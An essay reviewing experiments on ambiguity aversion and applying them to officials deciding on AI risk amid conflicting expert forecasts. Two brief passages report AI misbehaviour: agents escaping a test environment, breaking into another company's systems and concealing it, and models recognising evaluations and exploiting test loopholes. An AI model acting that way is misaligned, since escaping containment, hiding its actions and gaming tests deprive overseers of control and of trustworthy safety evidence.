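# Ambiguity Aversion Among Officials Facing Deep Uncertainty About AI Risk

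## What do officials not know about AI risk?

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for an option with known probabilities over a comparable one with unknown probabilities. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with bets on coloured balls. It matters for government because officials (elected politicians, civil servants, regulators, diplomats, military officers) often have to choose before anyone knows how likely the good and bad results are. Artificial intelligence is now a leading case. Governments must decide whether to test, license, restrict or leave alone systems that may help criminals break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon, or act outside their operators' control. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worst of these outcomes is.

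Some critics of AI policy think governments do too little, too late, while others think speculation has frightened them into costly measures. A dislike of unknown probabilities could in principle cause either failing. No published experiment seems to have measured that dislike in AI policymakers, so any argument that it does has to rest on evidence from other fields and on what governments have done.

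### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In "AI risk", as in everyday speech, "risk" means any possible harm. Economists use the word more narrowly. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but knows roughly how many will, and can treat the losses as a regular cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for nearly unique situations, which have no such group, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and even judge how good the estimate is, but has no set of similar decisions to check it against. Decision theorists now usually call this condition "ambiguity", meaning that the probabilities are unknown, imprecise or disputed.

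Knight thought that real cases of risk and uncertainty differ by degree, and AI harms do too. AI-assisted fraud resembles fraud that police forces already count, so officials can at least start from a record of losses. They have no record of humans losing control of a system more capable than its makers.

Deep uncertainty is broader than ambiguity, which concerns only probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces in the system relate to one another, what probabilities to put on the key quantities, or how to value the possible outcomes.

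Regulators have faced this kind of uncertainty before. Weisbach (2015) gives the example of arsenic in drinking water in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on law and deep uncertainty. Below a certain dose nobody knows how harmful arsenic is, and a study large enough to find out is impractical, yet the US Environmental Protection Agency must still set a limit. He also describes how American wildlife officials had to decide whether a species of lizard was in danger when the only method of counting the animals had been discredited.

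Disagreement about AI covers every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. In *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, Rough (2026) reports continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Researchers still disagree about whether artificial superintelligence (AI with far greater intellectual capacity than people) is possible, and whether anyone could control it. Better statistics on present-day harms would not settle that dispute, because it is about how the system works.

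### Ellsberg's two urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a pair of bets that test whether people choose differently when a probability is known than when they have to guess it. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and each ball is either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other holds an unknown mix, anywhere from no red balls to 100. A person draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour.

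Ellsberg asked people which colour they would rather bet on in each urn, and most had no preference. He then asked which urn they would rather draw from if red won the prize, and most chose the urn with the known mix of colours. Most chose that urn again when he made black the winning colour.

Each choice looks harmless, but together they fit no probability. Let *p* be the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn.

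- Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think red less likely in the unknown urn, so *p* is below 0.5.
- The chance of black in the unknown urn is 1 − *p*. Someone who prefers the known urn when black wins must think that this, too, is below 0.5, which puts *p* above 0.5.

No probability can be both below and above one half. An ordinary dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern either, because the prizes are the same for both urns and a person who thought red and black equally likely in the unknown urn would have no reason to favour either urn. Knight thought that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls has to treat the chances as equal. Ellsberg's subjects did seem to treat the colours as equally likely, since they did not care which one they bet on, but they still avoided the unknown urn.

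Ellsberg's bets were hypothetical, and he put them largely to colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how common the preference is. But they do show that it can survive reflection, because several economists and statisticians, including Leonard Savage, kept their choices after Ellsberg pointed out that these violated Savage's own axioms of rational choice. A small minority consistently preferred the unknown urn, which violates the same axioms. Letting people first see a tiny sample, such as one red ball and one black, made little difference.

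Ellsberg argued that the subjects were reacting to the quality of their information, which included its amount, type and reliability, and how far its sources agreed. This matters for AI because ambiguity in his sense can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the sources conflict. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

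### What is missing in the case of AI

Some of the ambiguity about AI is plain imprecision. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an OECD blog post that represents its three authors' views and not the organisation's, uses cyberattacks as an example. Officials may know that advanced AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy. Testing what a system can do still leaves officials unsure how often people will use it to do harm and how well defenders will cope.

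The best available figures on catastrophes are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In one question, the institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents gave one probability for a world where AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

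| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An official who does not know which scenario will occur is left with a range of 2% to 10% for the risk this century. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it is based on medians, which don't show how much individual experts disagree. Some of their answers may be very far from the median.

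The forecasters agreed more about lesser harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public gave 35%. In their written reasons, the forecasters disagreed more about whether harm would grow into a global catastrophe. Some expected earlier disasters to prompt protective rules in time, so part of the uncertainty about AI is about what officials themselves will do.

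Experts also contradict one another in public. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backed its warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The article also cites older estimates of 10–20% for extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly".

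These similar numbers refer to different predictions. Amodei's outcome is vaguer than extinction, and only Hubinger's estimate has a date. Hubinger also differs from the institute's panel much more than the shared "10%" suggests. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an event killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave more than twice that probability to everyone dying, in less than half the time. Axios adds that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it like a one-in-ten chance that their aircraft will crash. Officials misread the figure if they treat it as a measured frequency or dismiss it because nobody measured it.

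In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that surveys asking for the probability of catastrophe treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, leave no room for other ways of seeing the problem, and mask the diversity and doubt normal in science. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% of the answers to that question named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

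That 3% measures priorities rather than probabilities, so it undermines the forecasts less than it may seem to. A researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about misinformation. The answers are also more than two years old, from before the incidents of 2026, and under 8% of the people invited took part. The complaint about framing is stronger. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the answer had to be given as "one in X" odds, with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million. A figure that can change by a factor of 750,000 with the wording is a poor basis for policy by itself. Officials still need some numbers, because any decision about how much to spend on prevention implies at least a rough view of the odds.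 A range, with a note of who gave it and what question they were answering, is about the most they can honestly use.

Officials also don't know about harms, and routes to harm, that nobody has identified. Knight allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, and Lempert and colleagues warned that the long-term future may depend on factors that are hard to imagine from today's experience. Survey designers cannot ask for the probability of an event they have not thought of. A partial example comes from the summer of 2026, when, as Rough recounts, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took steps to conceal what they had done. The example is partial because safety researchers had discussed escapes in general for years, though it is unlikely that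 any official had assigned a probability to this particular chain of events.

### The evidence dilemma

More research would narrow some of these gaps, but waiting for it is risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

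Testing was supposed to ease the dilemma, but it has become harder to do well. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it once was. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards, without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

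Officials would face this dilemma even if they didn't mind ambiguity. An official who was sure that the chance of some disaster was 4% would still have to decide whether to act now or gather more information first. Slow policy on AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of ambiguity aversion.

### Aversion, avoidance and the test of a bad decision

Unlike Ellsberg's subjects, who had to pick an urn, officials can usually escape an ambiguous choice by postponing it, delegating it or keeping the current policy. Doing so is ambiguity avoidance, which is distinct from ambiguity aversion.

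Suppose a ministry wants to screen AI models before release and has two methods to choose from. The older one misses 5 dangerous models in 100. The newer one misses between 1 and 9, and the engineers see no reason to favour any figure in that range. A minister who picks the older method because its failure rate is known shows ambiguity aversion. A minister who orders another review, refers the decision to another agency or leaves models unscreened shows ambiguity avoidance, possibly for reasons unrelated to probabilities. Avoidance does not remove the ambiguity, because nobody knows how many dangerous models will be released while there is no screening.

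Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006), in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, ask how leaders can avoid being paralysed by deep uncertainty. Answering this requires telling paralysis from sensible patience, and with AI nobody can do that by comparing a decision with the true probability. A workable test is to compare the decision with the officials' own stated beliefs and values. Paralysis is delay that those beliefs and values do not justify, and overreaction is a measure more burdensome than they justify.

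In a hypothetical example of the test, a minister puts the chance of a $100 billion AI accident in the next decade at between 1% and 10%, and wants to minimize the expected cost to the country. A proposed measure would halve that chance, saving an average of between $0.5 billion (half of 1% of $100 billion) and $5 billion (half of 10%).

If the measure costs $0.3 billion, it is worth having at every probability the minister considers possible. A study that only narrows that range cannot change the answer, so delaying the measure until the study arrives is paralysis. If the measure costs $8 billion, it is too expensive even at a probability of 10%, and adopting it is an overreaction. At $2 billion, it is worth having only if the probability is above 4%, which is inside the minister's range. The test then cannot settle the choice, and it may be reasonable to wait for evidence about whether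 the probability is above or below 4%, provided that waiting does little harm. None of these judgments depends on whether the accident later happens.

Officials' stated values can change the result of the test. A minister who openly holds that catastrophes deserve more weight than their average cost might justify the $8 billion. If officials defend ambiguity aversion as a considered principle, as some of Ellsberg's colleagues did, then a delay that follows from it is not paralysis under this definition. Evidence that officials are averse to ambiguity would therefore not yet show that they decide badly. The test also does not detect beliefs that are consistent but badly wrong, which is a different fault. It cannot be applied to a minister who will say only that the danger is "small but serious," because that statement is too vague to distinguish patience from paralysis.

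## Why do people avoid unknown probabilities?

Ellsberg found that many people avoid the urn with the unknown mix, but his bets could not show why. The reason affects what to expect of officials. If people avoid unknown probabilities because they feel ignorant, a well-informed official may not mind them. If they fear criticism, officials may mind them more than the students who usually take part in these experiments. If they get the arithmetic wrong, training should help. Researchers have found some support for each of these explanations, though the evidence for the arithmetic one is weakest.

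### Feeling ignorant

People often prefer a bet with vague odds to one with exact odds when they think they know the subject. Heath and Tversky tested this in *Preference and Belief* (1991) with 23 psychology students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. Each student predicted 20 state results in the 1988 US presential election and 20 football games, and estimated the probability that each prediction was right. Heath and Tversky then made sets of three bets that were equally likely to win by the student's own estimates: one on a prediction in the strong subject, one on a prediction in the weak subject, and one on drawing a numbered chip from a box.

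The students ranked the bets in each set from first to third. The average rank was 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the chip and 2.23 for the weak subject. If they had simply disliked ambiguity, they would have put the chip first, because only the chip had a known probability. The preference also cost them money because they were overconfident, most of all in their strong subject, where their bets would have won 60% of the time, against 69% for the chip.

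Heath and Tversky also tested the idea at the 1988 Republican National Convention, where 100 volunteer workers judged whether George Bush would carry each of 13 states. For their home state, 70% preferred betting on their own prediction to betting on a lottery with the same stated chance. The volunteers were not officials, but they were closer to politics than most participants in this literature.

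The proposed reason is that people weigh the credit and blame a bet could bring them. An expert can take credit for a win and blame a loss on bad luck, while a novice looks lucky after a win and ignorant after a loss. On this account, people feel incompetent when they lack information that somebody could have. Of 184 subjects, 67% preferred guessing whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow to guessing, without checking, which way it had moved yesterday. They knew equally little about both, but yesterday's answer was already in the newspaper. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) has since built this distinction into the theory, in which people dislike betting on their ignorance only to the extent that they think the answer is knowable, and may even welcome uncertainty they regard as random.

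Competence explains only part of why people avoid unknown probabilities. Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) separated competence from ambiguity in three experiments and found that each had its own effect. In the first experiment, people preferred a chance bet with known odds to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity in the ability bet came from chance rather than from doubt about their ability.

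A bolder version of the theory is that people mind ambiguity only when they compare it with something clearer, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. Fox and Tversky (1995) called this comparative ignorance in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of Fox and Tversky's experiments, in which 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100 on a draw from a bag of poker chips. Students who priced tickets for two bags offered an average of $24.34 for the one with a known mix and $14.85 for the one with an unknown mix. Students who saw only one bag offered about the same for either kind, $17.94 for the known mix and $18.42 for the unknown.

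Others have struggled to reproduce that result. When Arlo-Costa and Helzner asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University a similar question, the gap was large even without a comparison. In one pair of groups, students offered about $15 for the known bag and $5 for the unknown one. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version of the questionnaire, so differences between the classes may account for some of the gap. But Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, also found a gap without a comparison, though a smaller one, and Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, found no support for the theory among 93 subjects. Comparison probably strengthens the dislike of unknown probabilities but isn't necessary for it.

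Officials usually compare risks. A spending paper that lists AI-assisted fraud, which has a record of losses, beside loss of control over AI, which has none, encourages the contrast between better-known and less-known risks that Fox and Tversky described. A minister who reads it may put more money into tackling fraud than one who reads about each problem separately.

### Fear of being judged

In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) ran five experiments to test six explanations, including that people suspect the ambiguous option is rigged against them and that they expect to blame themselves later. The experiments supported only one explanation, which is that people expect others to evaluate their decision and so pick the option that seems easiest to justify.

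In *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008) gave 41 students a hypothetical choice between an even chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. Half of those who answered anonymously chose the known chance, compared with 79% of those who first had to give their name and email address because a member of the economics department might ask them to explain their choice.

In their main experiment, which used real prizes, the researchers tried to remove the fear of criticism. They offered 140 students one of two film DVDs. Most students strongly preferred one film, but nobody else could guess which. Each student chose one of two stacks of cards, drew a card from it and threw a die to find out which DVD they had won. Every card in one stack gave even odds, while the odds in the other stack were unknown. Some students wrote down their preferred film in front of the experimenter.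 The others kept it to themselves, so nobody else could tell whether they had won or lost. For some students in each group, the unknown stack was also 50 cents cheaper. The table gives the share who chose the known odds.

| | Both stacks at the same price | Unknown stack 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter knew the preferred film | 65% | 43% |
| Student kept it private | 33% | 17% |

Privacy reduced the preference for known odds by about the same amount in both columns. Forty students had a favourite film, kept that preference private and chose the unknown stack. Afterwards, 26 of them said they had won the film they wanted, when about 20 would be expected to have won it. Some of them seem to have been embarrassed to have lost on an ambiguous bet.

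Trautmann and colleagues suggest that fear of negative evaluation may even be necessary for ambiguity aversion, but groups of 30 or 40 students and a €7 prize are limited evidence for such a broad claim. It is also odd that students mostly chose the unknown stack in private, when prices were equal, rather than being indifferent. The researchers attribute this to curiosity or the pleasure of gambling, which could also have hidden some remaining aversion.

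Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, repeated and extended parts of the original work in a larger online test with 804 Americans. Anticipated regret mattered about as much as evaluation by others, and the suspicion that the ambiguous option is rigged also mattered.

That suspicion can be reasonable. Chen and Schonger (2022) point out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that somebody else usually does know the "unknown" probabilities in these experiments. Similarly, an AI company may know more about its model's dangers than it discloses, and a regulator who relies on the company's description of the model would be right to allow for that.

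### Trouble with compound probabilities

An unknown urn can look like a two-stage lottery in which something determines the mix of balls, then someone draws one. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people avoid the unknown urn because they have trouble with the two stages. The experiment used four urns, each with ten balls that were red or black.

- The first held five of each colour.
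- The second held an unknown mix.
- For the third, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10, drawn at random, set the number of red balls.
- For the fourth, a similar draw between two tickets made the balls either all red or all black.

Subjects bet on a colour in each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The third and fourth urns involve no ambiguity, because everyone knows how each stage works. In the third, averaging over the eleven possible mixes gives red a chance of ½. In the fourth, the chance is also ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Someone who calculates these chances should ask the same price for the first, third and fourth urns.

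Only 23 of the 142 subjects asked the same price for every urn with known odds. Of those 23, 22 also asked that price for the unknown urn, so they were neutral towards ambiguity. Only 6 of the other 119 subjects were neutral.

An example shows how handling the stages separately can produce this. Suppose someone scores each possible mix by the square root of its chance of winning, so that going from no chance to a small one counts for more than going from a good chance to certainty, and then averages the scores. The first urn scores √0.5, or about 0.71. The third averages about 0.65, the same as a known 42% chance, and the fourth averages 0.5, the same as a known 25% chance. This person would also avoid an ambiguous urn if they imagined that its mix might be anything. About half of the subjects who departed from the simple sums fitted a pattern of this kind. The others fitted a theory in which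 the fourth urn is worth as much as the first and only the third is worth less.

Halevy's test may exaggerate the link between mishandling two-stage lotteries and not being neutral towards ambiguity. It required identical prices, so a subject who was only careless in naming them would fail both parts. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Almost a quarter of their subjects who handled two-stage lotteries correctly were still not neutral towards ambiguity, and all of these came from the more mathematically trained part of the group.

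Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested this more directly by teaching some students in Hamburg to work out two-stage probabilities and teaching others some Dutch grammar. Among those taught Dutch, people who disliked two-stage lotteries also tended to dislike ambiguity, as in Halevy's data. The probability lessons removed nearly all of the dislike of two-stage lotteries but hardly changed the dislike of ambiguity, both for envelopes of coloured stones and for bets on the share prices of companies listed in Hong Kong. Wu and colleagues conclude that the causation may run the other way, with people disliking two-stage lotteries because they cannot work out the probabilities and so experience them as ambiguous. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023), in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, also found ambiguity aversion among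 both sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects. Teaching officials probability is therefore unlikely to eliminate their ambiguity aversion.

### Gains, losses and long odds

Ambiguity aversion is common in ordinary life as well as in bets. White and Perfors, in *Ambiguity aversion in qualitative contexts*, found it in most of 24 short stories about matters such as work, friendship and health, though much more strongly in some than in others. But not everyone is averse to ambiguity. In Halevy's experiment, 28 of the 142 participants put the same price on the known and unknown urns, and the students Heath and Tversky studied sought out ambiguity in topics they knew well.

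Whether people avoid unknown probabilities also depends on whether they stand to win or lose, and on how likely that is. Most experiments test only one case, a prize at roughly even odds. *Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the research, reports that people tend to avoid unknown probabilities when they have a fair chance of winning something, but often prefer them when winning is unlikely. With losses the pattern reverses, and people often prefer unknown probabilities when a loss is fairly likely but avoid them when it is unlikely.

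One possible reason is that a small, uncertain probability has more room to be higher than lower. If the best estimate is 1%, the true figure can be at most one percentage point lower but may be many points higher. That possibility may alarm someone facing a loss but attract someone hoping for a prize.

An AI catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so this pattern suggests that officials would dislike the ambiguity about it, but the evidence is weaker here than for even bets. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), tested more than 500 people across gains, losses and different odds. People showed the usual aversion for gains at moderate odds, but with losses or lower odds they were mostly neutral or even preferred ambiguity. In such experiments, "unlikely" also tends to mean about one chance in ten, and the losses are small sums of money, so nobody can safely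 extrapolate from them to a 1% chance of mass death.

Decisions about AI also involve possible gains, such as faster medical research or lives saved by a safety rule. The experiments give a firmer reason to expect ambiguity aversion when officials think such a gain is fairly likely but cannot say how likely. An official could therefore be indifferent to ambiguity about the catastrophe but averse to ambiguity about whether the safety rule would work.

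### When experts disagree

Advice can be ambiguous because experts give imprecise estimates or because they disagree. Two engineers may both tell a minister that a screening method misses between 1 and 9 of every 100 dangerous models. Or one may say it misses exactly 1 and the other exactly 9. The range is the same in both cases, but when the engineers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

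Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, found that people generally prefer vague advice from sources that agree to precise advice from sources that conflict, and consider conflicting sources less credible. This preference may also depend on the kind of hazard. In experiments by Cabantous and colleagues (2011), American insurers tended to charge more under conflicting estimates than under imprecise ones for floods and hurricanes, but less for house fires. Theories in which people consider only the range of possible probabilities cannot explain such differences. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, reached the same conclusion from their own experiments, in which people treated the same set of probabilities differently in different contexts.

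Officials receive advice about AI that is both imprecise and conflicting. If conflict makes experts seem less credible, officials may discount all of them, including those who are candid about how little they know. Scientific advisers could reduce this risk by agreeing on a joint range before they report. But a joint range would be misleading if the advisers disagree about how AI works and not just about a number, because it would hide a disagreement that a minister could otherwise investigate.

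### What should be stronger in an official

These experiments mostly used students with little at stake, so applying the results to officials requires inference. Of the possible causes, fear of negative evaluation seems the most likely to be stronger among officials. Unlike the students in the DVD experiment, a minister cannot keep the preferred outcome private, because everyone knows that the minister wants to avoid a disaster. Officials also sign their decisions, and legislators and journalists can demand an explanation years later.

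It is less clear how this fear would affect officials' decisions. In the laboratory, the option with known odds is also the easiest to defend, but in government the easiest option to defend may be keeping an existing rule, copying another country's or, after a public scare, imposing a ban, even if nobody knows the odds under any of these.

Officials who oversee AI are also likely to feel more ignorant, because they constantly deal with companies whose staff know more than they do. This would apply most to ministers and generalist civil servants. Specialists in a government testing institute may instead trust their own judgement more than its record justifies, as Heath and Tversky's students did in their strong subject. Difficulty with compound probabilities probably matters least, because an official can ask a statistician to do the calculations.

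## Are public officials averse to ambiguity?

At least one experiment has given policymakers Ellsberg's choice. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) interviewed 80 participants at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. More than half were averse to ambiguity, a smaller share than among students. There is also evidence from studies of actuaries and national security officials, but none of this work is about AI.

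### Bets at the Paris climate conference

The 80 participants came from 49 countries. Forty-three were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation. Most of the others represented campaign groups, research institutions or companies, so only a little over half were officials in the ordinary sense. Each interview lasted about 15 minutes and began with questions about climate change. The participants then chose a colour, red or black, and bet that a ball drawn from an urn would match it. A correct bet was worth €50, but Berger and Bosetti paid only one person in 50, chosen at random.

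There were four urns:

- The known urn held 50 red and 50 black balls.
- The coin-toss urn held either 100 red balls or 100 black ones, and a fair coin decided which.
- The experts' urn held an unknown number of balls. One expert said that all of them were red and another that all of them were black. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records.
- The unknown urn was Ellsberg's, with 100 balls in an unknown mix.

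Participants compared the known urn with each of the others and could say they had no preference. Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan.

| Urn compared with the known urn | Group | Preferred the known urn | No preference | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn | Conference participants | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| | Students | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9.0% |
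| Experts' urn | Conference participants | 51.2% | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| | Students | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.3% |
| Coin-toss urn | Conference participants | 30.0% | 51.2% | 18.8% |
| | Students | 17.5% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

The experts' urn comes closest to the advice ministers get about AI, although AI experts rarely contradict each other so flatly. Someone who trusts both experts equally has an even chance of winning, and someone who trusts one slightly more can get better than even odds by betting on that expert's colour. The known urn is therefore never the better bet, yet about half the conference participants preferred it.

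The 80 participants were volunteers, and even a random sample of 80 policymakers would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on the 57.5%. It is safer to say that aversion was the most common attitude in the sample than that most policymakers are averse to ambiguity.

The comparison with students also doesn't show that policymakers mind ambiguity less. The students bet for €15, all of them received money for one of their choices, and two-thirds had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty. They worked at computers, while the conference participants answered an interviewer face to face. Trautmann and colleagues found that people choose known odds more often when others can judge them, so the interviews may have raised the Paris figure.

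### Is it only poor arithmetic?

Berger and Bosetti conclude that the aversion is not just a failure to calculate. They tested this with the coin-toss urn, which works like Halevy's fourth urn. Anyone who calculates correctly should be indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known urn. If poor arithmetic caused ambiguity aversion, the people who were indifferent between these two urns should also have been neutral about the unknown urn.

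Of the 41 conference participants who got the sum right, 22 (54%) still preferred the known urn to the unknown one, compared with 24 (62%) of the 39 who got it wrong. Getting the sum right therefore made little difference to ambiguity aversion. It made more difference to preference for the unknown urn, which only 2 of those who got the sum right chose, compared with 10 of those who got it wrong.

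Background also made little difference to whether participants were neutral about the unknown urn. Among those from member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 29% were neutral, compared with 25% of those from other countries. This was despite a large gap on the coin-toss test, which 74% of the OECD group passed, compared with 28% of the others. Participants who made better use of climate statistics earlier in the interview also passed more often, but were no more likely to be neutral.

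The evidence is weaker for the negotiators, who had the most say in the talks, and bad arithmetic could still explain their responses. Only 15 of the 43 passed the coin-toss test, against 26 of the 37 other participants. Of the negotiators who failed, 82% were not neutral about the unknown urn, compared with 47% of those who passed. This looks more like Halevy's result, in which the two went together. It does not prove that bad arithmetic was the cause, because the causation may run the other way, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Berger and Bosetti's breakdown by role also combines negotiators who avoided the unknown urn with those who sought it.

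Actuaries calculate insurance risks for a living, so they make a cleaner test. Aydogan and colleagues recruited 84 of them at a congress in Berlin in 2018, with an average of 13 years' experience, and compared them with 125 Bocconi students. Everyone bet on the colour of a card from various decks. By offering a series of choices between each bet and a sure sum of money, the researchers estimated what the bet was worth to each person. They then calculated an ambiguity premium:

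premium = (value of the known deck − value of the unknown deck) ÷ the larger of the two values

The average premium was 0.190 for actuaries and 0.191 for students. At that premium, someone who would trade a bet on the known deck for €80 would trade a bet on the unknown deck for about €65.

Students and actuaries differed when the bet was complicated but unambiguous. In one case the deck was equally likely to have 25% or 75% red cards, which gives each colour a chance of ½. The students' average premium for avoiding this deck was 0.136, while the actuaries' was 0.023, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Students who disliked this two-stage deck also tended to dislike the unknown one (a correlation of 0.48), but among actuaries there was almost no link (0.11).

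Bosetti concludes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that ambiguity aversion is more like a preference than an error in calculation. That seems right for the actuaries.

Berger and Bosetti suggest treating ambiguity aversion as a rational response to uncertainty, but their data cannot establish that it is. People can calculate correctly and still have a preference that serves them badly, and critics Berger and Bosetti cite argue that ambiguity aversion can lead people to avoid useful information.

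### How negotiators used climate forecasts

Officials' work involves forecasts on which experts disagree, rather than bets on urns. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) studied how 217 participants at the Paris conference, more than half of them negotiators, used such forecasts. Each participant first gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. The researchers then showed them 30 climate models' predictions for a particular path of emissions, and asked for the probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path.

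About 19% of participants adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them. Another 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. On average, participants' second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecasts. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than both the other participants and a comparison group of business students preparing to play negotiators in a simulation.

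Distrust of uncertain science is only one possible explanation for this. Negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. Some participants may have misunderstood the question and allowed for their own doubts about whether emissions would follow the stated path. Conference participants were also more confident in their first answers than the business students were, which suggests that some of them underestimated the uncertainty.

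The study also tested whether it is better to hide or show disagreement between models. Some participants saw only the average forecast and the range that covered 90% of the models. Others also saw the models that fell outside that range, and a third group saw a dot for every model. The format with dots brought answers closest to the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C. Participants rated all three formats as equally credible. The format made no significant difference to the business students.

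So advisers to these officials lost nothing by showing how far the models differed. That is encouraging, given Smithson's finding that people consider conflicting sources less credible. But the climate models all predicted some warming and disagreed only about how much a given path of emissions would cause, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible at all. A chart with a dot for every expert might work well for estimates of AI-related fraud but badly for estimates of human extinction.

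### Vague words and disagreeing analysts

National security officials also have to act on uncertain advice, and American intelligence agencies usually express that uncertainty in words such as "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether using numbers would change officials' decisions. They surveyed 407 people on two advanced military education programmes, mostly American officers but also civilian officials and officers from other countries. Participants read fictional cases, such as a plan to rescue hostages from ISIS in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that there was a 65% chance.

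If officials dislike vague probabilities, they should be more willing to act when probabilities are given as numbers instead of words. In one group of 199 officials, numbers made them less willing. Average support for the raid, on a seven-point scale, was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group, 208 officials read three different cases, and numbers did not significantly change their overall support for action.

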